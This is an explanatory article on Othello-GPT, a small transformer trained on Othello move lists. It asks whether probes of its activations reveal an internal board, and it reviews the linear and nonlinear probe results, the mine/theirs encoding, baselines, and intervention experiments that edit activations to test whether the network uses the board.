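# Do Othello-GPT's probes show a world model? The correlational objection and the reply from interventions

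## What is Othello-GPT, and what did the first probes find in it?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Its only task is to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves for their 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations*, which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They gave it no board and no rules, yet the moves it predicts are almost always legal.

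There are two competing explanations for how Othello-GPT predicts legal moves. It may internally represent which squares are empty, black or white, and derive the legal moves from that. Or it may rely on what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves (corners come late, this square often follows that one), without representing the board.

People argue over the same two explanations for large language models, which also learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. That argument is hard to settle because nobody can write down the whole "world" that a text describes. In Othello, the world is 64 squares whose state a short program can compute exactly from the move list, so a researcher always knows what a correct internal board would have to contain.

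### The game

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define a move as "outflanking", which means placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's colour. The player must then flip the outflanked discs in every such line to that colour. A placement that outflanks nothing is illegal. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

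Legality therefore depends on colour, and colour is hard to follow from a move list. Kenneth Li's essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), uses the moves E3, D3, C4 as a sample. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black's E3 traps E4 against E5 and turns it black. White's D3 traps D4 against D5 and turns it white. Black's C4 then traps D4 against E4 and turns it black again. D4 has changed colour twice, though it appears nowhere in the move list. The third move is legal only because the first two changed the colours of E4 and D4, which were both on the board from the start.

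Later in the game, a disc placed at one edge can flip six others, all the way to a disc of the same color at the opposite edge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast this with chess, where the move history shows fairly directly which piece stands where. In Othello, a black disc placed three moves ago may well be white by now. The lists also don't mark passes, so after a pass, counting moves no longer shows whose turn it is.

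### The network and its training

The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the centre four are occupied before play begins). The network first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list. These vectors start out random, so nothing in the input shows that B4 and C4 are neighbours, and any such geometry in the network has to come from training.

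The vectors then pass through eight layers. In each layer, eight attention heads carry information from earlier moves to the current one, and a block of artificial neurons processes the result. The heads and the neurons each read the vector and add their output to it instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the eighth layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest move into 60 scores, one per square, and the scores into probabilities for the next move.

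The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a list of moves. They change with every list, while its weights, about 25 million numbers set during training, stay fixed from game to game. The vector at move 20 can reflect only moves 1 to 20, so if the network represents the board at that point, that representation would be in the activations up to that move.

During training an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the move actually played receives more probability. Winning earns nothing. Li and colleagues trained separate versions of the network on two kinds of data:

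- a "synthetic" set of 20 million games made of random legal moves, with another 3.8 million held back for testing;
- a "championship" set of about 140,000 games between expert players, of which four fifths went into training.

The random games contain no strategy, so the rules are essentially all that a network can learn from them.

Li and colleagues then took games from outside the training data and checked, at every step, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights. The championship version probably did worse than the random-game version because it had far less training data; the random-game set has nearly 180 times as many games. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a post on the forum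 LessWrong, first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy, but its author later settled on the difference in data as a simpler explanation. From here on, "Othello-GPT" means the version trained on random games unless stated otherwise.

Later tests confirm the low error rate and show where the network is weakest. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions. Directly after a pass, when the move list does not show whose turn it is, this fell to 98.67%. The error rate there is more than twenty times the average. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. This stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58. The two results do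 not conflict, because a network can rank a legal move first and still assign some probability to illegal ones.

### Could it be memory?

Othello-GPT can't have memorized every possible game, which would have let it predict moves without tracking the board. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the number of possible game records at roughly 10^58, while the training set contains only 20 million games. But a training set of that size covers the first few moves thoroughly, so the network might rely on memorized openings for longer than one would guess.

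Li and colleagues tested this by training a new network on 20 million new games, none of which began with C5. Black's four possible first moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, are mirror images or rotations of one another, so excluding C5 removed a quarter of the game tree. The network's error rate was 0.02%. The paper is not entirely clear about whether the test games all began with C5 or included all four openings. Even if only a quarter of them began with C5, and every error fell in that quarter, the error rate there would still be about 0.08%.

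Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some boards from the missing branch also turn up in games that start elsewhere. They reply that the network receives only sequences of moves, never boards, and that every sequence starting with C5 was new to it. That seems right as far as memorised sequences go. The test is weaker evidence against the possibility that the network learned a large collection of rules of thumb about which squares tend to become playable after which others. Such rules could also carry over to the missing branch, and the network could use them without representing the board. Distinguishing these rules from a representation of the board requires looking inside the network.

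### Reading the activations

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict some property of what the network is processing. Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on many games and recorded the 512 numbers in the residual stream after a given layer, at a given move. An ordinary Othello program supplied the true board at that move. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe on 80% of the examples to classify the recorded vectors as "black", "white" or "empty", then counted its mistakes on the other 20%. They kept Othello-GPT's weights fixed while training the probes.

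They tried two kinds. A linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where *x* is the vector of activations and *W* holds three sets of 512 weights, one set per answer. The probe forms three weighted sums, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Such a probe can add up evidence, but it cannot make the meaning of one number depend on the value of another. A nonlinear probe can, because it has a hidden layer in between:

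$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe compute combinations that no weighted sum can express.

A probe's error rate means little without a baseline. The obvious baseline is to always answer "empty", but the paper gives two error rates for it, 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. They add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them is probably an accuracy mislabeled as an error. A better baseline is the same probe on an untrained Othello-GPT, whose weights are random. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves it was given, and a probe can use it. For instance, whether a square is occupied follows from the move list by simple addition. The difference in error between the trained and random networks measures what training adds. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes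 of Li and colleagues got wrong after each layer.

| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
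| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did badly. At best they misclassified 20.4% of squares, about 13 on a full board, and their error was only a few percentage points lower on the trained network than on one with random weights. The nonlinear probes' error on the trained network fell to 1.7% after layer 7, or roughly one wrong square per board. On the random network, adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped, and the error stayed between 25% and 26.4%. A probe of this size evidently cannot reconstruct the board from the traces of the moves that a random network preserves. Training had changed the activations in a way that made the board far easier for the nonlinear probes to recover.

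Li and colleagues repeated the probe training 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to explain the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report a similar contrast on the released network, with about 75% accuracy for linear probes and up to 98.7% for nonlinear ones.

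Probes with a moderate number of hidden units were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for very long. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network needs time to register a change and later loses some of that information. They also plotted the learned weights for each of the 64 squares as a point in three dimensions. Neighbouring squares tended to land near each other, forming something like a bent version of the board's grid. This is weak evidence, since the probes for the random network also produced a grid, though a jumbled one.

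Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe and argued that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, in a representation that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". If so, no fixed direction in the 512-dimensional space stands for "this square is black", and any probe or later layer that reads the board has to use a nonlinear computation. Their evidence for nonlinearity was the failure of one kind of linear probe, trained to tell black from white.

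They were more careful about claiming that the network uses the board. An accurate probe shows that the right classifier can recover the position from the activations, but not whether Othello-GPT uses that information to predict moves.

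## Could a probe find a board that the network never uses?

In principle, a probe could find a board that the network never uses. Li and colleagues address this objection in the paper that reported the probes. They cite a review of probing by Yonatan Belinkov, then describe experiments that edit the network's activations.

People usually put the objection in one phrase, that probing is correlational. It contains three separate doubts:

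- The probe may compute the board itself, from activations that hold only the moves or a half-finished version of the board.
- The probe's accuracy may come from simple facts about the input, such as who placed each disc.
- The network may hold the board and never use it to predict a move.

Better probes and baselines can do much to settle whether the probe computes the board itself and whether simple facts explain its score, but they cannot show whether the network uses the board.

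This question is older than Othello-GPT. From about 2015, researchers trained classifiers to read properties such as tense or part of speech from the activations of language-processing networks, and some took a high score as a sign of how the network did its task. Belinkov (2021) collected the criticisms that followed in *Probing Classifiers*. One of the main criticisms is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe's score reflects what the activations contain but doesn't show whether the network uses that information for its task.

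### Does the probe compute the board itself?

In the March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes an extreme case in which a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board itself. The probe would be perfectly accurate, but this would show only that the activations still contained the moves.

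In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this kind of risk. They probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, using data with 45 labels. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and trained the probes again. The activations can't contain a property the researchers have just made up, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising which word has which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe was much better at memorising random labels, so its success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this method as the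 standard check, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to language models' reasoning.

Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to other properties. The state of an Othello square depends on the whole list of moves, so a probe could not predict it well by memorising one label per move. The danger is that the probe itself computes the board from information about the moves. The relevant control is a network with random weights, and the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues failed to recover the board from one.

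That makes the extreme case very unlikely, but it leaves open a milder one, in which the trained network does most of the computation and the probe adds the last step. Nanda suspected this because he expected networks to represent features linearly, each as a direction in the space of activations. A weighted sum is then enough to read a feature, and if a linear probe can find it, the network has already computed it. The linear probes had failed, so either Othello-GPT was an exception or they had been trained to read the wrong feature. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought that the representation was truly nonlinear.

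#### The neuron that changed colour

Nanda found the answer by studying a single neuron. He ran the network on the first 30 moves of a game, then ran it again with a different 30th move, which made the square C1 illegal. (Nanda calls this square C0 because he numbers from zero.) He then copied the activations of individual neurons from the original run into the altered one to see which would restore the network's high score for C1. One neuron, L5N1393, restored 75% of the difference in score by itself.

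Nanda next looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the reverse. Within a game, the colours alternated with the player to move. When he swapped the colours on every other move, D2 always held an opponent's disc and E3 always held a disc of the player about to move. With C1 empty, this pattern makes C1 a legal move, because a disc placed there outflanks the one on D2. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations came with this pattern, but the pattern does not fully describe the neuron, because Nanda also found positions that had the pattern and a negative activation.

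You can train a probe to classify each disc as "mine" or "theirs", meaning whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This distinction is all the network needs, because the legal moves stay the same if you swap every disc's colour and the player to move.

#### Why the linear probes failed

Suppose the activations contain two features, whose turn it is and whether a disc is mine or theirs. A disc's colour follows from the two together:

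| Player to move | The disc is | So its colour is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | theirs | black |

Neither feature tells you anything about colour unless you also have the other. Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or, and no linear boundary can sort its four cases. To see why, let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be +1 for mine and −1 for theirs. A linear probe has to find numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

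$$s = at + bm + c$$

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding them gives *c* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, and adding those gives *c* < 0. No choice of weights can do both.

A hidden layer with just two units solves the problem. The sum ReLU(*t* + *m*) + ReLU(−*t* − *m*) equals 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. So the nonlinear probes needed to do very little computation of their own, which is consistent with their failure on the random network. Nanda guesses that they learned this exclusive-or, but he did not analyze one to check.

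Nanda tested this guess about the encoding by training one linear probe on Black's turns only and another on White's. Both were nearly perfect on the middle part of the game. Their directions were close to opposite, as they should be if the network encodes "mine", which means black on one turn and white on the next. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on all turns with the labels mine, theirs and empty, and tested them on 1,000 new games. Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for the linear black/white probes and 98.7% for the nonlinear ones.

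The 75% accuracy is even less impressive when the empty squares are taken into account. Averaged over a game, about 47% of the board is empty, so the higher of the two figures that Li and colleagues give, 52.95%, is the correct error rate for always answering "empty". A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would be right about 73% of the time. The linear black/white probes were finding the empty squares and learning almost nothing about colour.

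This settled the disagreement in Olah's favour, and Wattenberg is a co-author of the paper that confirmed it. The original claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear was wrong. The result strengthened the claim that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, because a probe that can only take weighted sums is far less able to compute the board on its own. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that read only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that read only from the opponent's, which fits the same encoding.

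### How much of the board follows from simple facts?

A linear probe can still add up clues, and Othello has good ones. A square is empty until someone plays there, and many discs still have the colour they started with. The random-network baseline of Nanda and colleagues doesn't help much in judging how accurate such clues could make a probe, because at 34 to 37% it is lower than the score for always answering "empty".

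Garg measured the clues by training classifiers on short summaries of the move list, without access to Othello-GPT. Classifiers given only the move number and the square's position were right 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 66% when the summary also included whether anyone had played the square in the last four moves, which player had, and how far the square was from the latest move. The richest summary added whether anyone had ever played the square, who had, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Classifiers given this summary were right 80% of the time for black/white labels and 81% for mine/theirs.

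Garg calls this accuracy the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fix the board completely. What matters is how much of the distance between the two a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe, for example, had an accuracy of 0.89, so *U* = (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.45. The probe achieved 45% of the accuracy gain that requires taking flips into account.

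| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe has a negative value because it did worse than a classifier that ignores flips. As another check, Garg gave linear probes both the placement summary and the activations. Adding the activations barely changed accuracy with black/white labels (76.8% to 76.7%) but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% with mine/theirs labels. Nearly all of that gain has to reflect flips.

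The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original work used, and so describes the results as lower bounds. Measured against the same floor, the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported gives a *U* of about 0.92, the same as for the linear mine/theirs probe. The comparison is rough because the test positions were different, but it suggests that most of the shortfall came from Garg's smaller training set rather than from anything missing in the network.

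*U* also depends on the choice of floor. Garg points out that a summary which estimated flips by rules of thumb would score higher than 80%, and using that score as the floor would lower every value of *U*. The 80% floor doesn't account for such rules, so it can't rule them out. But they would have to be remarkably good to explain an accuracy of 99%, and applying rules that get almost every flip right is in effect computing the board. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. These reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97.1%, so the activations contain the flips themselves as well as their results.

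### Could the board be there and do nothing?

None of these improvements settles whether the network uses the board that a probe finds. An accuracy score is calculated by comparing the probe's answers with the true board, without using the network's predicted moves.

Suppose the layers after the sixth in a network use the directions that encode the board. We could copy the network and change the weights of those later layers so that the copy ignores these directions. For any list of moves, both networks would still have the same activations after the sixth layer, so any probe trained there, linear or not, would be equally accurate on both. Even 100% accuracy therefore wouldn't show whether a network uses the board.

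A transformer can easily keep information it doesn't use, because whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Nanda mentions that a probe might pick up a "vestigial" feature or a side effect of some other computation. It might also pick up a consequence of the feature it is supposed to detect. In his own results, a group of neurons at first seemed to mark particular squares as empty, but their outputs turned out to match even better the directions that raise a square's score as the next move. Since a playable square is always empty, a probe for emptiness can partly be detecting the network's prediction.

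There is experimental evidence that networks encode information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did no better on networks trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

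This is somewhat less worrying for Othello-GPT than it looks. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors that another system had already learned. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60 and 63%. Othello-GPT also starts from random vectors, and its probes reach 99%. Nanda also estimates that its board takes up two directions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. It would be odd for training to fill a quarter of that space with something that doesn't help predict moves, especially since the board determines which moves are legal.

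Still, this is an argument about what training is likely to produce, not a measurement of what the network does. Othello-GPT was also trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Nanda expects dropout to encourage redundant copies, so a probe could be reading a copy of the board that the network doesn't use.

Experiments on language models don't give a general answer either, and Belinkov describes two that changed activations and had different results. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at subject-verb agreement in test sentences. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by deleting the directions that linear probes relied on. They found that removing a property could make little difference to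 the model's predictions even when the property was easy to probe.

Belinkov advises intervening whenever the question is whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues did this with their nonlinear probes, and Nanda and colleagues later did the same with the simpler mine/theirs directions.

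## Do edits to the activations show that the network uses the board?

The edits largely show that the network uses the board. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's activations to flip the colour of one disc, the network usually predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The main doubt is whether such an edit changes a representation of the board that the network uses to work out its moves, or changes the predicted moves directly.

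### Editing one disc

Li and colleagues begin with an unfinished game, choose a square and decide what it should hold instead. The edit then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the moves so far, stop after a chosen layer, and take the 512 numbers at the latest move.
2. Give these numbers to the nonlinear probe for that layer and measure how far its output is from the edited board.
3. Change the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and repeat until the probe's output shows the new state of the square.
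4. Put the changed numbers back, let the network compute its next layer, and edit again, continuing to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves of the edited board.

The third step is gradient descent:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

As before, *x* stands for the activations and *p*(*x*) for the probe's output. *B′* is the edited board, and α sets the size of each change. The loss 𝓛 measures the distance between *p*(*x*) and *B′*. Probe training uses the same kind of procedure, but it adjusts the probe instead of the activations.

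The edits have to continue through the later layers because the vectors at earlier moves still reflect the real game, and attention heads carry information from those vectors to the latest move. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. After more edits in later layers, the network stopped changing it back.

Suppose Black opens with C5, which flips D5. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and White can play C4, C6 or E6. If we change D5 to white, the legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, and a successful edit has to make the network predict these five. B5, D3 and F5 are new, and C6 is no longer legal because it depended on flipping D5. No real game can reach this board, since the first move always leaves four discs of one colour and one of the other. The network therefore can't have learned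 these five moves from a game that reached this position.

To score an edit, Li and colleagues count the *N* legal moves on the edited board and take the network's *N* most probable moves. The score is the number of illegal moves on this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it, so a perfect edit scores 0. In the example, *N* is 5. A network that ignored the edit would probably rank C4, C6 and E6 first and fill the other two places with moves that are illegal on the original board. If those two were also illegal on the edited board, the list would contain three illegal moves and omit three legal ones, for a score of 6.

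Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. The edits worked best when they started at layer 4, averaging 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The null intervention, which scores the unedited predictions against the edited boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable boards had any mistake.

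### Adding a single vector

Nanda was wary of gradient descent because it is such a powerful tool. It tailors each edit to the position and can push the activations far from anything that occurs in a normal game. The network's moves might then change in a way that has little to do with how it normally works.

The mine/theirs encoding made a much simpler edit possible. Nanda and colleagues take the direction that a linear probe uses for, say, "D5 is mine" and add it to the activations at every layer:

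$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The vector *v* depends on the layer, the square and its new state, but not on the game. In the example above, White is about to move, so turning D5 white means adding the "mine" vector for D5. The researchers tested this on 1,000 cases. They also tried erasing discs to leave occupied squares empty, which never happens in Othello.

| Edit | Null intervention | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
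|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple edit worked at least as well as the complicated one. It is also stronger evidence, because the vector contains no information about the other 63 squares. Any part of the new predictions that depends on those squares must come from the network.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the feature that marks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this feature for one such disc should make the network treat it as unflipped. This edit worked less well, but it still reduced the average error to 0.486, from 1.686 for the null intervention.

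### Does the edit only rewrite the list of legal moves?

The best counter-argument comes from gjm's LessWrong post *Large language models learn to represent the world*. You can usually infer a good deal about the board from which moves are legal. Any network that predicts legal moves must contain information about them, so a probe might reconstruct the board from that information. Editing the activations until the probe shows a different board would then amount to changing the information about legal moves. The predictions would change to match, and we would learn little from the experiment beyond the fact that the network predicts legal moves.

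The trouble with this argument is that one fixed vector can't specify which moves should become legal. Suppose Black opens with D6 instead of C5. D5 flips again, and White has the same three legal moves as before. Now make the same edit to both boards:

| Black's opening | White's legal moves | Legal moves after D5 becomes white |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| D6 | C4, C6, E6 | C4, D3, D7, E6, F5 |

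The lists are identical before the edit, and the added vector is the same, yet B5 has to become legal on one board and D7 on the other. Which move becomes legal depends on whether Black has a disc on C5 or D6. To get both boards right, the later layers have to combine the new state of D5 with the states of its neighbours. A vector that only raised the scores of certain moves would raise the same ones each time, and it is hard to see how that could average only 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases.

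Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on other discs when they edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. The probability fell most when they edited the squares that made the move legal. If a move outflanked discs in two lines, changing one line did not remove the move from the predictions, because the other line still made it legal.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides another test, using transformers trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs, and outflanked discs disappear instead of flipping. Chawla and colleagues trained probes on ordinary Othello games and used the probes' directions to edit boards in the variant. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with probes trained on the variant itself. The same discs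 allow different moves under the two sets of rules, so directions that represented Othello's legal moves should have produced the wrong moves in the variant. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and caution that editing all eight layers may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

An edit can also replace the whole vector. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the network on 5 million games and ran a linear probe backwards, turning a board from a different game into 512 numbers. These numbers overwrote everything in the residual stream at the latest move, after one layer, including any list of legal moves stored there. The new vector was a weighted sum of the states of single squares, and such a sum can't express the condition "this disc is theirs and the one behind it is mine", on which legality depends. Yet after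 overwrites in the middle layers, the network's predictions closely matched the new board and, though imperfect, clearly separated legal from illegal moves. Across about 28,000 such edits, layers 4 and 5 gave the best results.

The depth at which edits work also counts against gjm's interpretation. If the probes were decoding a list of legal moves, edits should work best just before the output. But when Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output changed and the predicted moves did not change to match, apparently because too little computation remained for the edit to affect them.

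In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained an "inverse map", a small network that takes a board and produces a vector of activations, and used its output to overwrite one layer of their own Othello network. They scored the result from −1, when the predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited one. The score was +0.81 after layer 5 and fell to +0.16 after layer 8. When they repeated the experiment with a network that predicts the next image of two moving discs, the score was still +0.55 after the last layer, and the inverse map was writing a partly finished version of the next image into the activations. That is very close to what gjm suspected in Othello, but the pattern across the layers is different from the one in the Othello network.

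The middle layers contain a good deal of information about legal moves alongside the board, though, so the two aren't cleanly separated. When Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final step directly to the activations after layer 4, the top move was already legal about 92% of the time.

gjm proposed a test of the argument: check whether probes are more accurate in positions where the legal moves come closer to determining the board. There does not seem to be a published result. The post itself notes a complication, which is that the network may simply work better early in the game.

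Counting gives a partial answer. With ten empty squares left, there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 lists of legal moves, but far more ways to colour the 54 discs. A probe that relied on the list would do badly in such positions. The linear probes become less accurate near the end of the game, but their average accuracy of 99.6% leaves little room for a large drop. In a later review of the post, gjm called the Othello paper good evidence that even small transformers can build internal models.

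### Single layers, late games and shallow networks

Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as some language models do after an intervention. Nanda's earlier edits to a single layer had partly worked, but they needed tuning, and the network tended to give newly legal moves less probability than moves that had been legal all along.

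Later work suggests that editing one layer can be enough. Baldwin got nearly perfect results in some cases by adding vectors only after layer 4. In one failed case, changing A1 should not have affected the legal moves, but the network gave B4 a low probability. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. The network's prediction was correct for the board that the edit had actually produced.

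The second half of the game is harder to interpret. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's top *N* moves were all legal. If the network always derived its moves from the full board, the probes should get the board right at the earlier layer. But from about move 30, the legal moves often came first, increasingly so as the game went on. The trend remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares on which the legal moves depended.

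This may be because simpler rules work well late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet edits to 1,000 positions after move 30 gave an average error of only 0.112, compared with 1.988 for the null intervention. The network may use both a shortcut and the board, or its early layers may produce a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board. In either case, the board affects the predictions, but the network probably doesn't rely on it alone.

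Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that edits had weaker effects late in the game. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and edited a single layer to match the board that the other move would have produced. Over 50 games, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and had no visible effect in the last two layers. They suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game, but the late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. The results may differ because the network can more easily undo an edit to one layer than an edit to all of them.

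Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of its board, but editing that board did not change the predictions as it should. Here the probe found a board that the network doesn't use. This is expected, because only the final step comes after the single layer, and that step can't combine the states of several squares. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave results similar to those of the full-size network.

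### Could an edit work through a dormant pathway?

An edit can also change the predicted moves without showing that the network normally uses the board. Suppose the vector *v* has two parts, *u* and *w*. In normal games, *u* varies with the board, but no later layer uses it. The other part, *w*, stays constant in those games, but changing it would affect later layers. A probe could then read the board from *u*, while the edit changed the moves through *w*, a pathway that plays no part in normal games.

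The danger of activating a dormant pathway is greater when researchers choose a direction because editing along it changes the output. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, and a part of the activations that never varies doesn't help a probe do that. A dormant pathway would also have to work out the legal moves correctly on hundreds of boards. Still, training with dropout may have given the network backup pathways that could do this, so the objection has some merit.

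Two experiments by Brodjian and colleagues help show whether the network uses the board in its ordinary predictions, because they leave the board unchanged. In the first, they stopped the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, and the predictions hardly got worse. Those layers evidently work from the vector at the latest move. In the second, they replaced that vector with one that the inverse map generated from the true board. The predictions stayed close to the originals when the replacement was made after layer 4 or 5, but not after other layers. The board is therefore nearly enough for the network's ordinary predictions at that depth. Testing whether the network also needs the board would require deleting the board directions and checking whether the predicted moves become illegal.

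### Can researchers edit every board that a probe can read?

Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules of Othello to see when edits stop working. Two of their variants let a player move to any square next to one of their own discs, and discs never flip in two of the variants. They trained a separate network of the same size on each game, then edited one disc after 20 moves in 1,000 cases per game. In the table, probe skill is the share of errors that a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state. The other columns use the scale from −1 to +1.

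| Rules | Probe skill | Adding a vector | Gradient descent | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent moves, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent moves, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard moves, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All three methods work on standard Othello, about equally well for reachable and unreachable boards. In the bottom row, the probe is perfect but the edits do almost nothing. Under those rules every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The network never needs to represent colour separately, and a probe can read the board perfectly even from a network with random weights.

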